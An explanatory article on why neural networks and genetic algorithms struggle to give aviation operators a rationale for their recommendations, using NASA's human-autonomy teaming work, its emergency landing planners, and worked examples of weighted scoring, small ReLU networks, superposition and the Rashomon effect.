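# Why neural networks and genetic algorithms struggle to give operators a rationale for their advice

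## What did the designers of human-autonomy teaming say neural networks and genetic algorithms cannot do?

Human-autonomy teaming is an approach to designing automation for work that people still supervise. Its proponents want the automation to share goals, reasons and confidence with its operator, as a colleague would. The operator is the person who must act on the system's advice or answer for it, such as a pilot or an airline dispatcher (who plans and follows flights from the ground and shares responsibility for them with the captain). Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California developed a version of this approach for aviation in the 2010s. Much of it relies on what they call bi-directional communication, in which the operator and the automation can inform, question and correct each other before a decision. For example, the operator can object to a recommendation and get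 a revised one, and the system can point out a problem with the operator's plan.

Lachter, Brandt and colleagues (2017) turned this exchange into a general template in *Beyond Point Design*, but warned that bi-directional communication may not work with neural networks or genetic algorithms. They wrote that such methods "lack the structure necessary to provide a rationale" for their ratings and recommendations. A rationale here means the considerations that led a system to its recommendation, stated so that the operator can check and dispute them.

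A neural network is a model that computes its output through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. The weights are set by training on examples rather than by hand. A network that rated airports for an emergency landing would take in figures on the weather, the runway and other factors, and return a score for each airport. The use of networks with many layers is called deep learning, and it accounts for much of the recent progress in AI, including today's language models.

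A genetic algorithm is a search method that starts with a set of candidate solutions, such as possible routes, and then keeps, recombines and randomly alters them according to how well they score. The people who set up the search normally write the fitness function, which is the formula that scores each candidate. The operator sees the one or more high-scoring candidates that remain at the end.

### Four problems with automation

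The problems that the NASA group wanted to solve help explain the warning. Lachter, Brandt and Shively list four in their April 2017 slides, *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming*. Automation is brittle, meaning that it works in the situations its programmers foresaw and fails in others. It is opaque, so operators cannot easily follow what it is doing. Operators misplace their trust, relying on automation for things it cannot handle or ignoring it where it would help. And people who mostly watch a machine work lose track of the state of the system, which makes it harder to take over when the automation fails.

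These problems tend to occur together. An operator who trusts the automation too much does not notice that a reading has moved outside the range the automation can handle. The automation then quits or becomes unreliable, and an operator who is out of practice has to work out the situation from displays that showed little of it. The NASA researchers blame this sequence for a number of airline accidents. In a July 2017 talk, Lachter and colleagues compared the automation to something behind emergency glass. People do not know when to break the glass, and a pilot who does has no idea what is going on.

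The April slides propose a remedy for each problem. To counter opacity, Lachter and colleagues want the system to present its rationale and confidence in terms the operator can easily understand. To counter misplaced trust, they again propose displaying the rationale, which helps the operator judge when to trust a recommendation. Their remedy for brittleness is negotiation, which adds human flexibility to the system's behavior. To keep operators in the loop, they propose negotiation and an interface that the operator directs. A method that cannot give a rationale therefore cannot fully provide the first two remedies, and it would weaken the other two because negotiation has little substance without a rationale.

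Human-autonomy teaming was modeled on the airline cockpit. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes how airlines began training crews in teamwork after accidents in which the crew was at fault. In one, a United Airlines flight ran out of fuel; in another, a faulty landing-gear indicator distracted an Eastern Air Lines crew until the aircraft crashed. The training, called crew resource management, teaches that information must travel up the chain of command as well as down. In one technique, a pilot announces an intended action, a colleague verifies it, and both monitor the result. Shively and colleagues want people and automation to work the same way, exchanging ideas and backing each other up.

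The analogy assumes that software has reasons it can give for its advice, which is not guaranteed. A captain who asks a first officer "why?" can count on some kind of answer, because people can usually give reasons for what they propose, whether or not those are the real reasons.

The group's list of tenets, the principles that make automation a teammate, has varied over the years. In the abstract of the April slides Lachter and colleagues name two key ones, bi-directional communication and operator-directed authority. The slides themselves spell out eight:

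- transparency
- communication of rationale
- communication of confidence
- shared language
- shared goals
- shared plans
- an agreed allocation of responsibility
- as little guessing as possible at what the operator intends

By October 2017, Shively listed three tenets of human-autonomy teaming in *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, with transparency as a separate tenet. Shively (2021) added shared situation awareness and meaningful human control in *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)*, bringing the total to five. Every version includes bi-directional communication.

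### The bi-directional communication pattern

The 2017 template is a design pattern, a description of a recurring problem together with a general solution that designers can reuse. Shively, Brandt and colleagues, in *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, trace the idea to the architect Christopher Alexander. One of Alexander's patterns addresses the problem that pedestrians feel small wherever fast cars and people meet, and its solution is to raise the walkway. Programmers later adopted patterns for software. A pattern describes the kind of solution that has worked and leaves the details to the designer. Work on patterns for automation continues, for example at the Dutch research organization TNO, where van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, treat team design patterns as a shared language.

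Lachter and colleagues developed their pattern with a NATO working group on human-autonomy teaming. Their diagram shows the automation and the operator side by side, with the same stages of work: identify and analyze the problem, generate options, analyze the options, and select one. A channel between them carries what each needs from the other. The exchange covers authority (who may decide what) and six other items, which are easiest to see in one of the group's examples, a car navigation system.

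| Item | What it could be in car navigation |
|---|---|
| Problem | The driver has to reach a destination by a certain time |
| Options | Possible routes, including one the driver proposes |
| Constraints | Things that rule a route out, such as a one-way street |
| Weights | How much the driver cares about each factor, such as avoiding surface streets |
| Confidence | The chance that a new route will really turn out faster |
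| Rationale | Why the system recommends this route |

For most of these, information passes both ways between the operator and the system. A driver can set the weights, and the system can show that no route satisfies them. The driver can also add an option for the system to evaluate. In the version for pilots, Shively lists what an operator should be able to ask: "Why did you choose A? What about B?", how sure the system is of A, and how close B came. "Why A and not B?" is a contrastive question, which calls for the difference between two options rather than a full account of either. The operator can also give the system a fact it lacks, such as that a third alternative has poor emergency medical services.

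A pattern of this kind includes a section on applicability, where its designers state when to use it and when not to. That section lists two exceptions, one of which is the warning about neural networks and genetic algorithms. The other is for urgent situations, which leave no time for a full exchange. The group's answer there is to negotiate beforehand, at a calmer moment. Lack of time can defeat any exchange, including one between two people, and earlier preparation can relieve it. But the exception for neural networks and genetic algorithms would still apply if the operator had plenty of time.

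Lachter and colleagues word the warning cautiously ("may not work") and support it with no experiment or citation. On the April slides, and again on the slides for the July talk, they wrote only that the pattern may not suit automation "that lacks structure (e.g., neural networks)". Genetic algorithms appear only in the published chapter. The "e.g." means that the slides don't exclude genetic algorithms, but they do suggest that the group was thinking mainly of neural networks.

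The group also did not define "structure". The pattern itself suggests that a system has the needed structure if its calculation contains separate parts that correspond to options, constraints and weights, so that an operator can identify one and dispute it. NASA's own diversion planner, which scores landing sites on named factors such as runway length and weather, has parts like these. On this reading, the worry about a neural network is that its numbers do not correspond to anything an operator would call a factor.

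By 2021, Shively was listing what the pattern requires of an AI system instead of methods to which it might not apply. The requirements include explainability, a common mode of communication, and some measure of the system's own confidence. The list leaves open whether any particular method can meet them.

### Rationale, explanation, justification and transparency

Writers on automation often use these four words interchangeably, but the 2017 claim is hard to assess without distinguishing them.

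Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher best known for her work on situation awareness, distinguishes explainability from transparency in *Explainable and Transparent AI* (2019). She describes explainability as often backward-looking, focused on why, and separate from the system's actions. Transparency works in real time and belongs in the operator's interface. It shows what the system is doing and why, what it will do next, and whether it can handle the conditions ahead or the operator needs to step in.

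Three years later, *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, made much the same division. It splits transparency in the broad sense into "display transparency", which is real-time, and explainability, which is retrospective and covers the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation. It defines an explanation as information about the rationale underlying a decision, generally given after the decision. By this definition, a system with no rationale would be unable to explain its decisions.

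An explanation of a recommended route is backward-looking because the system has already finished its computation, but the operator still has to make a decision. The National Academies committee thinks that explanations in fast-moving situations mainly help operators understand the system better next time, while decisions in the moment depend on the real-time display. It also allows that explanations can inform a decision directly when there is time to review a recommended course of action before anyone acts on it. Bi-directional communication mostly applies when there is time for such a review.

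A justification gives reasons for thinking that a recommendation is good, whether or not those reasons helped produce it. Suppose a system recommends an airport because its training data contained many landings there, and a separate program then lists the airport's long runway as a reason to land there. That may be a good reason, but the operator still doesn't know what the system responded to. The operator therefore has little warning of when the system will go wrong, which matters when deciding whether to rely on its next recommendation.

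Having a recorded rationale does not guarantee a useful explanation either. The National Academies committee describes MYCIN, an early expert system built from explicit rules, which could display the chain of rules behind each conclusion. These traces helped people trust the system and see its reasoning, but they often included more than the person wanted to know or followed a line of reasoning the person did not understand.

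### Three claims in one sentence

The 2017 warning bundles together three claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

One claim is that neural networks and genetic algorithms contain no rationale, meaning that nothing in their calculations corresponds to considerations an operator could recognize and dispute. The answer may differ between the two methods, because people write a genetic algorithm's fitness function but not a network's weights.

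Another assumption is that nobody can supply the missing rationale by other means. Lachter and colleagues do not state this, but their conclusion depends on it, because otherwise a designer could attach a separate explaining procedure to the network and keep using the pattern. Experts already differed on this point. Endsley agrees that learning algorithms have no rules to provide, but adds that such rules can be extracted, and cites work she co-wrote in 1997. The National Academies committee is more pessimistic about deep learning, and thinks that explaining such systems "on a deep, causal level may not be possible." These positions are compatible if the extracted rules only approximate what the network does. The open question is then how good the approximation has to be before an operator can safely argue with it.

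The remaining claim is that questioning the system's advice fails without a rationale. The group's own design gives some reason to doubt this. Lachter and colleagues provide for three kinds of query, "A v. B", "Why?" and "What If?", and only "Why?" plainly requires a rationale. A system that can score any option can compare two of them, or show how a score changes when the operator changes an assumption, without giving a reason for either result. But the operator cannot tell from the scores alone whether they reflect the right factors, and the rationale was displayed to show this and so guard against misplaced trust.

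## What must a rationale give an operator?

NASA's diversion planner is a useful standard for judging rationales because its calculation has parts that an operator can recognize. Lachter and colleagues compare its two versions, both research prototypes, in their April 2017 slides. The Emergency Landing Planner (2007 to 2012) helped pilots with a damaged aircraft choose where to land. Its successor, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (2013 to 2017), served a ground station and also handled less serious cases, such as a sick passenger or a storm at the destination.

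### How the Emergency Landing Planner rates a runway

The Emergency Landing Planner searches for a path to every runway within range and lists the options from lowest to highest risk. In *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*, Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues measure risk as expected deaths, including deaths on the ground. They estimate it from the probability of safely completing the flight to the airport, the approach and the landing.

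The route consists of straight legs. For a leg of D nautical miles, the formula is:

P(leg) = (P(stable) × P(light)^S)^D

P(stable) is the chance of keeping control of the aircraft for one mile in calm air. P(light) is the chance that an undamaged aircraft gets through a mile of light weather, and S is the severity of the weather, from 1 (light) to 5 (extreme). Meuleau and colleagues set P(light) to 0.9, so an undamaged aircraft in extreme weather has a chance of 0.9^5, or about 0.59, of getting through one mile and about half a percent of getting through ten. They concede that this may be too low, but it keeps the planner away from storms. The probability for the whole route is the product of the probabilities for its legs, with a further factor for each turn. Meuleau and colleagues also multiply in 0.99 per mile for the risk that the damage gets worse. Over 100 miles that factor alone comes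 to 0.37, so the results make more sense as a way to rank options than as real odds, and they use them only for ranking.

For the approach, the planner multiplies the probability of the final leg by one term for visibility and one for the cloud ceiling. The ceiling term is 1 if the ceiling is at least 1,000 feet above the decision altitude, the height at which a pilot who can't see the runway must give up the approach. The term falls steadily to 0 as the ceiling drops to that altitude.

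The landing has its own product:

P(runway) = P(length) × P(width) × P(speed) × P(crosswind)

The version of the model in the April slides adds a term for the runway's surface. To get the length term, the planner allows about 40 feet of runway for each knot of landing speed, after subtracting any headwind. If the runway is too short, the term is the available length divided by the required length. An aircraft that has to land at 175 knots with no headwind needs 7,000 feet, so a 5,600-foot runway gets 0.8. A 35-knot headwind would reduce the requirement to 5,600 feet and raise the term to 1.

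Logarithms turn this product into a sum with one term per factor:

log P(runway) = log P(length) + log P(width) + log P(speed) + log P(crosswind)

If the length term is 0.8, the crosswind term is 0.9 and the width and speed terms are both 1, the probability of a successful landing is 0.72. In natural logarithms, the short runway contributes -0.22 and the crosswind -0.11, for a total of -0.33. The short runway therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the penalty. The width and speed contribute nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The same method applies to legs of the route, where the weather term becomes D × S × log P(light), so the penalty grows in proportion to both the miles flown and the severity of the weather. An operator could dispute any of these terms individually.

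The sum does not cover everything in the model. A cloud ceiling below the decision altitude makes the approach probability 0, which has no logarithm, so it rules the approach out however good the other factors are. Emergency facilities enter as an exponent on the runway probability. Having none doubles the logarithmic penalty of a risky runway but makes no difference at a runway where the landing is certain to succeed, so any explanation of their effect has to mention the runway. The sum also explains the probability for only one phase of the flight, while the planner ranks options by expected deaths, which also depend on how many people live under the approach path.

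### What operators could see

Pilots saw very little of this calculation, and Meuleau and colleagues did not intend to display the numbers. *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment* (Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues) describes the cockpit display, a small screen without color that showed five options per page. Under each runway were two-letter codes for its main risks, such as RL for runway length and CE for a cloud ceiling close to the minimum. These codes are real reasons because they come from the risk model. But they only identify what is wrong with an option, and a pilot who has to choose needs to know why it is still better than the others.

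When NASA moved the planner to a ground station, pilots noticed that it did not fully explain its recommendations. Dao, Koltai and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations*, report that pilots apparently did not understand why the top recommendation came first in 27% of trials. One pilot complained that the planner "didn't tell me why it didn't take the closest airport".

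The Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner took more into account, including medical facilities, but at first it had a similar problem. In *Human-Automation Teaming*, Battiste, Lachter and colleagues quote a participant who was "not always sure what the tool was prioritizing: weather, distance, or time" and so relied more on personal judgment. They report that operators could already adjust the weights in that version, but this apparently did not make clear to this participant what the planner was prioritizing.

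*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, describes the next version, which put the factors and weights on the screen. The operator first calls a "play", a prepared plan for a type of event. The play divides the tasks between operator and automation and sets the weights. A table then shows how each recommended airport does on each factor. The operator can move sliders to change the weights and run the query again.

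Brandt and colleagues illustrate this with a medical emergency. The play gave extra weight to medical facilities and arrival time, and the planner recommended Cheyenne, which had a trauma center 3 nautical miles from the airport. Denver's airport was closer to the aircraft but farther from its trauma center.

### Cheyenne or Denver?

A version of this case with invented numbers shows what an operator can get from such a planner. Suppose the planner scores each airport from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on time, medical care and safety, then adds up the weighted scores. The weighted sum is also an assumption, chosen as the simplest way to combine the factors.

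| Factor | Weight | Cheyenne | Denver | Effect on Cheyenne's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (T) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | -0.06 |
| Medical care (M) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.15 |
| Safety (S) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | -0.02 |
| Weighted total | | 0.79 | 0.72 | +0.07 |

The last column is the weight multiplied by the difference between the two scores. For medical care, that is 0.5 × (0.9 - 0.6) = 0.15.

In this example, the queries that NASA's pattern allows become four questions.

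**Why Cheyenne?** Medical care supplies 0.45 of its 0.79 points, time 0.18 and safety 0.16. The recommendation rests mostly on medical care.

**Why not Denver?** Cheyenne's advantage in medical care (0.15) outweighs its disadvantages in time (0.06) and safety (0.02). The first answer didn't show that arrival time is a reason to prefer Denver. Time adds 0.18 to Cheyenne's total, so an operator who saw only that total might count the arrival time in Cheyenne's favor.

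**What if time matters more?** With weights of 0.5 for time, 0.3 for medical care and 0.2 for safety, Denver scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.73. If the operator keeps safety's weight at 0.2 and shifts weight from medical care to time, Denver scores higher once time's weight passes 0.44. The disagreement is then about whether this patient's condition makes speed that important, which the operator can discuss with the crew or a doctor.

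**How sure is the system?** The table shows that Cheyenne leads Denver by 0.07, but not how likely the ranking is to be right. If Cheyenne's medical score were below 0.76 instead of 0.9, Denver would win. To estimate how likely that is, the system would need data on how often its hospital information is wrong or out of date, which a weighted sum does not include.

Even when a planner gives a probability, the operator has to know what it is a probability of. Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, showed pilots statements such as a "34% chance" of completing the approach and landing. They had to explain in training that this meant a 34% chance of landing on the first attempt, not a 66% chance of crashing. The figure also doesn't measure confidence in the recommendation, since a runway with a 34% chance could still be the best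 one available.

The planner's probabilities also depend on knowing what the damaged aircraft can still do, such as how slowly it can fly and how steeply it can bank. Meuleau and colleagues call this their biggest assumption. If the information about the damage is wrong, the planner will produce equally precise numbers, and the pilot won't be able to tell from them that there is an error.

### Five tests for a rationale

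Ho and colleagues borrow a broad view of transparency from Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, who describes it as a process for establishing shared awareness and shared intent between a human and a machine. In the Cheyenne case, shared awareness means that the operator and the planner use the same facts about the two airports, and shared intent means that the weights match the operator's goals. An operator can check both only if the rationale is faithful, expressed in the operator's terms, contrastive, open to correction and quick enough to use. These five tests apply equally to rationales from neural networks and genetic algorithms.

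A rationale is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the recommendation. One way to check is to change the factor said to be decisive. If medical care put Cheyenne ahead, giving both airports the same medical score should remove its lead, and it does, with Denver then winning by 0.08. A rationale is plausible if it is convincing, whether or not it is faithful. If the display listed safety as the reason for choosing Cheyenne, an operator might find that plausible because a smaller airport has less traffic. But the explanation would be false, because safety counts in Denver's favor here.

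A faithful rationale can still describe a bad calculation. After trying the planner in a flight simulator, Meuleau and colleagues concluded that it should penalize crosswinds more when the rudder is damaged, and give more weight to speed at touchdown because tires can blow. They had also left out rough terrain near the approach path, which the pilots considered. A faithful list of factors would at least let a pilot notice that terrain is missing, while a plausible list written to satisfy pilots might include it and hide the omission.

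The second test is whether the rationale is in terms the operator thinks in. A dispatcher doesn't think in expected deaths or logarithms, even though they are exact. Lachter and colleagues report that pilots found the planner's numeric output misleading, so the display switched to descriptions in English. Brandt and colleagues also replaced some scores with ordinary quantities, such as distances in nautical miles. In the study by Ho and colleagues, one explanation for rating a runway unacceptable was that "the landing crosswind is too high for a safe landing", which a pilot can check against the weather report.

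Putting probabilities into words loses detail, though. Ho and colleagues called a 56% to 75% chance of landing "fair" and a 76% to 89% chance "good". Runways at 75% and 76% therefore get different labels, while runways at 56% and 75% get the same one. An operator who wants to know how close the second choice came still needs the number, or a plain statement that the top two are nearly equal.

A contrastive rationale has to address the alternative the operator has in mind, which for the pilot quoted by Dao and colleagues was the closest airport. In an example from Meuleau and colleagues, the planner recommends that a damaged aircraft over Arizona fly around a line of thunderstorms to land on runway 03 at Flagstaff. Runway 21 at the same airport is closer and has better winds, so a pilot might well ask why the planner didn't recommend it. The reason is that the approach to runway 21 leads through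 the storms. A full account of runway 03 could list its length, width and facilities without explaining this.

Contrasting two options also shortens the answer, because the system can leave out any factor on which they are equal. But the system must be able to rate the option the operator proposes. The ground-station planner could rate airports it had not recommended. The Emergency Landing Planner covered only officially recognized airports and runways, so it could not rate a highway or a river, and could not have told a pilot why it didn't recommend one.

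A rationale is open to correction if the operator can dispute part of it and get a revised recommendation. This matters most when the operator knows something the system doesn't. Ho and colleagues included such cases in their study. The planner's recommendations didn't account for a passenger's medical emergency in one case or a shattered windshield in another.

Sliders allow only some kinds of correction. In the invented example, suppose the operator learns that Cheyenne's trauma center has just closed. The operator needs to change Cheyenne's medical score. Lowering the weight of medical care would be wrong, because medical care matters as much as before and Denver's score for it is still valid. A rationale therefore has to show priorities (the weights) separately from facts (the inputs), so that the operator can correct either one.

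Finally, the exchange has to fit the time available. The Emergency Landing Planner could produce its ranked list in under six seconds, according to Meuleau and colleagues, but pilots need longer to read and think about it, and they have little attention to spare in an emergency. The two-letter codes were quick to read but left out the comparison. A full table of factors and weights suits a dispatcher at a desk better than a pilot struggling to control the aircraft. A short contrastive answer, with the table available on request, would be a reasonable compromise.

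### What the planner leaves unexplained

The table shows that medical care had a weight of 0.5, but not why. The same is true of the numbers in the risk model. Meuleau and colleagues chose 0.9 for light weather as a starting point. They chose 0.99 for further deterioration as a placeholder until the aircraft's diagnostic systems could supply an estimate. They also assumed that a crash in a populated area would kill people across at least a tenth of a square mile. In the later planner, each play has preset weights, and Lachter and colleagues found that participants did not always understand a play's goal.

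Operators may well disagree with such choices. Some pilots in the study by Ho and colleagues wanted more weight on thunderstorms, distance or maintenance problems. A pilot can use sliders to change a weight and see the result. But the planner cannot provide an argument for its original weight that might persuade the pilot or that the pilot could refute. Any such argument has to come from the people who set the weights, and the operator will see it only if they wrote it down.

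The scores themselves raise the same problem. Someone had to decide how much worse a trauma center ten miles from the airport is than one three miles away, and a display of weighted scores doesn't include the reasons for that decision.

Part of the advice also comes from a search. The 2009 planner examined only some of the possible routes over, under and through bad weather, and Meuleau and colleagues note that it was not guaranteed to find the best one. It could compare the risks of any two routes it had found, but if a pilot asked why it had not proposed another route, the reason might be that the search never tried it.

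## Why does a neural network hold no ready-made rationale?

NASA's planner can list its factors and weights because people built the calculation out of them. A neural network's calculation is just as explicit, and anyone with access to the network can look up every number in it. But training sets most of those numbers to make the outputs accurate, whether or not the numbers would mean anything to an operator.

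### How a network computes its output

The layers of a network consist of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0, so that relu(x) = max(0, x). The results become the inputs to the next layer. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, write each layer as:

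h(i) = f(i)(h(i-1) W(i) + b(i))

Here h(0) is the input, W(i) is the table of weights for layer i, b(i) holds its biases and f(i) is its non-linear function. Working through the layers in order is called a forward pass. Without the non-linear functions, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

A network with two hidden units (units between the input and the output) is small enough to follow by hand. Let T be an airport's score for time and M its score for medical care, as in the Cheyenne example, and let the output be:

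f = relu(T) - relu(T - M)

| | Cheyenne | Denver |
|---|---|---|
| Time (T) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Medical care (M) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Hidden unit relu(T) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Hidden unit relu(T - M) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Output | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When T is no higher than M, relu(T - M) is 0 and the output is T. When T is higher, relu(T - M) is the excess, and subtracting it leaves M. So for non-negative inputs, the output is the lower of the two scores, min(T, M).

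The network rates an airport by its weaker factor, and an operator could use this rule as a rationale. Cheyenne gets 0.6 because of its arrival time, and Denver gets 0.6 because of its medical care. An operator who thinks that a long flight matters less when the hospital is excellent can object to the rule. So a neural network can contain a rationale. The rationale is readable here because the network has only two hidden units, its inputs have familiar names, and its weights were chosen deliberately.

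### What training rewards

In a real network, the weights usually start out random and training adjusts them. Suppose the tiny network has the right weights except that the weight on the relu(T - M) unit is -0.5 instead of -1. A dispatcher has rated Denver 0.6, and the network should learn to match that rating. The forward pass gives 0.8 - 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7, which is 0.1 too high. Training typically minimizes a measure of error, such as the squared difference, which here is 0.01.

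The next step is to work out how the error would change if the weight changed slightly. This slope, or gradient, is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04. It is positive, so lowering the weight reduces the error. With a step size of 1, the weight moves from -0.5 to -0.54, and the next forward pass gives 0.692 instead of 0.7. Real training calculates such a slope for every weight at once and repeats the adjustment over many examples.

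This calculation uses the dispatcher's rating but not the reason for it. The dispatcher might have given Denver 0.6 because its trauma center is far from the airport or because they expected a long wait for an ambulance. The error and the adjustments are the same either way. Training favors any set of weights that produces outputs close to 0.6.

Two networks can compute exactly the right function with different hidden units. The formula relu(M) - relu(M - T) also equals min(T, M), but its second hidden unit measures how far medical care exceeds time, while the original network has a unit that measures how far time exceeds medical care. Both networks have zero error on every example, so the error gives no reason to prefer either one.

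Adding reasons to the training data would not by itself solve the problem. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Riedl, 2019) describes systems in which a second network learns to translate the first network's internal state into explanations that people gave while doing a similar task. Training then rewards text that resembles a person's explanation, so it tests whether the explanation is plausible but not whether it reflects how the first network reached its output.

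### Why a complete record is not a rationale

Even a modest network has too many numbers to read one by one. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained networks to recognize spoken letters from 617 acoustic measurements. With two hidden layers of 256 units each and one output per letter, such a network has about 230,000 weights and biases. A full record of one forward pass would include all of them, plus the outputs of 538 units.

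This record would be faithful, since anyone could use it to repeat the calculation and get the same output, but it would fail most of the other tests for a rationale. It would not be in the operator's terms, and nobody could read it in the time available. If the network rated airports, comparing the records for Cheyenne and Denver would give hundreds of differences between unit outputs, without showing which ones mattered to an operator. An operator who disagreed with the recommendation could change a weight, but would not know which one to change or what else the change would affect.

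Riedl makes a similar point about the question "why did you do that?" A true description of the processing might be that, over many trials, this action was most likely to maximize future reward in similar situations. The operator learns nothing about the current situation from this. Riedl adds that people can't trace their decisions back through their neurons either, so they give a plausible account afterwards. A complete map of a first officer's brain would be no more use to a captain than 230,000 weights. But the first officer can also answer in words, whereas a network trained only to rate airports outputs only ratings.

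### What makes larger networks hard to read

One obstacle is that inputs interact. In the weighted sum used for Cheyenne and Denver, raising the medical care score by 0.1 adds 0.05 to any airport's total. In the min(T, M) network, the same increase adds 0.1 at Denver and nothing at Cheyenne, where time is the weaker factor. The importance of medical care in this network therefore depends on the arrival time.

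For any single airport, the network's output is still an exact weighted sum of its inputs. Each ReLU is either on (passing its total through) or off (giving 0), and once that pattern is fixed, only weighted sums remain. At Denver the tiny network reduces to 0 × T + 1 × M, and at Cheyenne to 1 × T + 0 × M, so an operator who applies Denver's weights to Cheyenne will be wrong. A network with 512 hidden ReLUs has up to 2^512 on/off patterns, although real inputs would produce only a tiny fraction of them.

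Considerations can also be spread across units. Suppose one unit computes T + M and another T - M, with no ReLU. For Denver, they output 1.4 and 0.2. Neither number is the time score or the medical score, but half their sum is the time score, 0.8, and half their difference is the medical score, 0.6. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rotation of this kind to show that every unit can respond to two features (properties of the input that the network represents) without any loss of information. Someone looking at one unit at a time would not find those features.

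Finding a rationale in a network's units is even harder when a layer has more features than units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighboring directions overlap, so reading one feature also picks up about 0.31 of each neighbor's value. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for storing more features than there are dimensions.

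Shi and colleagues work through an even simpler case, in which a network stores two features in a single number. Suppose a is 1 if an airport's only long runway is closed, b is 1 if the nearest hospital has a burn unit, and each is otherwise 0. The network stores h = a - b. Then relu(h) recovers a and relu(-h) recovers b, unless both are 1. In that case h is 0, as if neither were true. If each feature applies to one airport in a hundred, independently of the other, this error affects one airport in ten thousand. Average accuracy would barely drop, but the errors would all fall on unusual combinations, and an emergency may well involve one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that safety-critical features may need cleaner directions for this kind of reason.

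A unit that serves several unrelated features is polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names, depending on the context. Superposition would explain such units, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that it is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic units can form even when a network has enough units for all its features. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes in trained models. The cause makes little difference to an operator, because a unit that responds to four unrelated things does not correspond to any one consideration.

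Even a feature with a unit of its own may have no name. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that people can understand, but thought it important to include features that people might not understand. Their example is AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes and might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described. An airport-rating network could likewise learn a combination of wind, traffic and time of day that predicts trouble. An exact statement of that combination would be faithful to the network, but a dispatcher would have no word for it and little basis for disputing it.

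Researchers have developed methods to separate features that share units and to estimate how much each input contributed to an output. But these methods give additional estimates that someone has to produce and check.

### Equally accurate networks can use different grounds

Suppose every airport in the training data has a medical score M at least as high as its time score T, as Cheyenne does. A network that computes min(T, M) and one that outputs only T will then fit the data equally well, and both will rate Cheyenne 0.6. If the operator learns that Cheyenne's trauma center has closed and sets M to 0, the first network's rating drops to 0 and the second's stays at 0.6. The first network rates Denver 0.6, and the second rates it 0.8.

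Breiman (2001) called this sort of multiplicity, in which many different models have about the same minimum error rate, the Rashomon effect. The name comes from the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Breiman also described a culture of modeling that treats the inside of the model as complex and unknown and judges the model by the accuracy of its predictions. The Rashomon effect shows that this standard is limited for an operator, because accuracy on the available data doesn't determine the grounds for a recommendation. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) adds that models with similar accuracy under familiar conditions can behave differently elsewhere, so testing them under familiar conditions is not a reliable way to choose between them.

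Apicella and colleagues measured the effect by training pools of 100 networks with the same design and training data. The networks differed only in random details: their starting weights, the order of the training examples, and which units were temporarily switched off during training. When all three varied, accuracy on handwritten digits averaged about 95.5%, with a standard deviation of around half a percentage point. The researchers then compared which input features four attribution methods ranked highest for pairs of networks that gave the same answer to the same input. Networks with similar accuracy sometimes had different top features. On the three datasets of tabular measurements, the top features generally overlapped least when the starting weights varied.

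This is suggestive but not conclusive. Apicella and colleagues warn that different attributions do not prove that two networks work by different mechanisms. Conversely, in the min(T, M) example, two networks with different hidden units can agree on every possible input.

Many different models can perform a task equally well, which is known as the Rashomon effect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfect explanation describes just one arbitrary model from this set, and that another training run could have produced a different one. An operator who has spent several months learning when to trust a network may therefore have to start again after it is retrained, even if its measured accuracy has not changed.

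Breiman suggested combining many good models into one. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) objects that this may leave the same problem, since there may also be many equally good combinations.

Several simple models can also fit the same data about equally well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) reports that researchers can now list or represent whole sets of near-equal models, both for decision trees and for a family of models based on weighted sums. If NASA had fitted its planner's weights to past diversions, several sets of weights might have done equally well. But an operator could see that a model gave medical care a weight of 0, and object. With a network, the operator might find out only when the trauma center closed and the rating didn't change.

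### How hard is it to find the shortest reason?

An operator might ask only for the shortest list of facts that guarantees the result, rather than an account of the whole calculation. Barceló and colleagues study this question for models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. They define a sufficient reason as a set of input values that guarantees the output, whatever the other values are.

Suppose a model gives an airport 5 points for a long runway, 3 for a trauma center and 1 for available fuel, and accepts it if the total is at least 4. For an airport with all three, the long runway is a sufficient reason for accepting it, because 5 points are enough on their own. The trauma center and the fuel, which total 4 points, are together a longer sufficient reason. The formal problem is to decide, for a given model, input and number k, whether there is a sufficient reason with at most k values.

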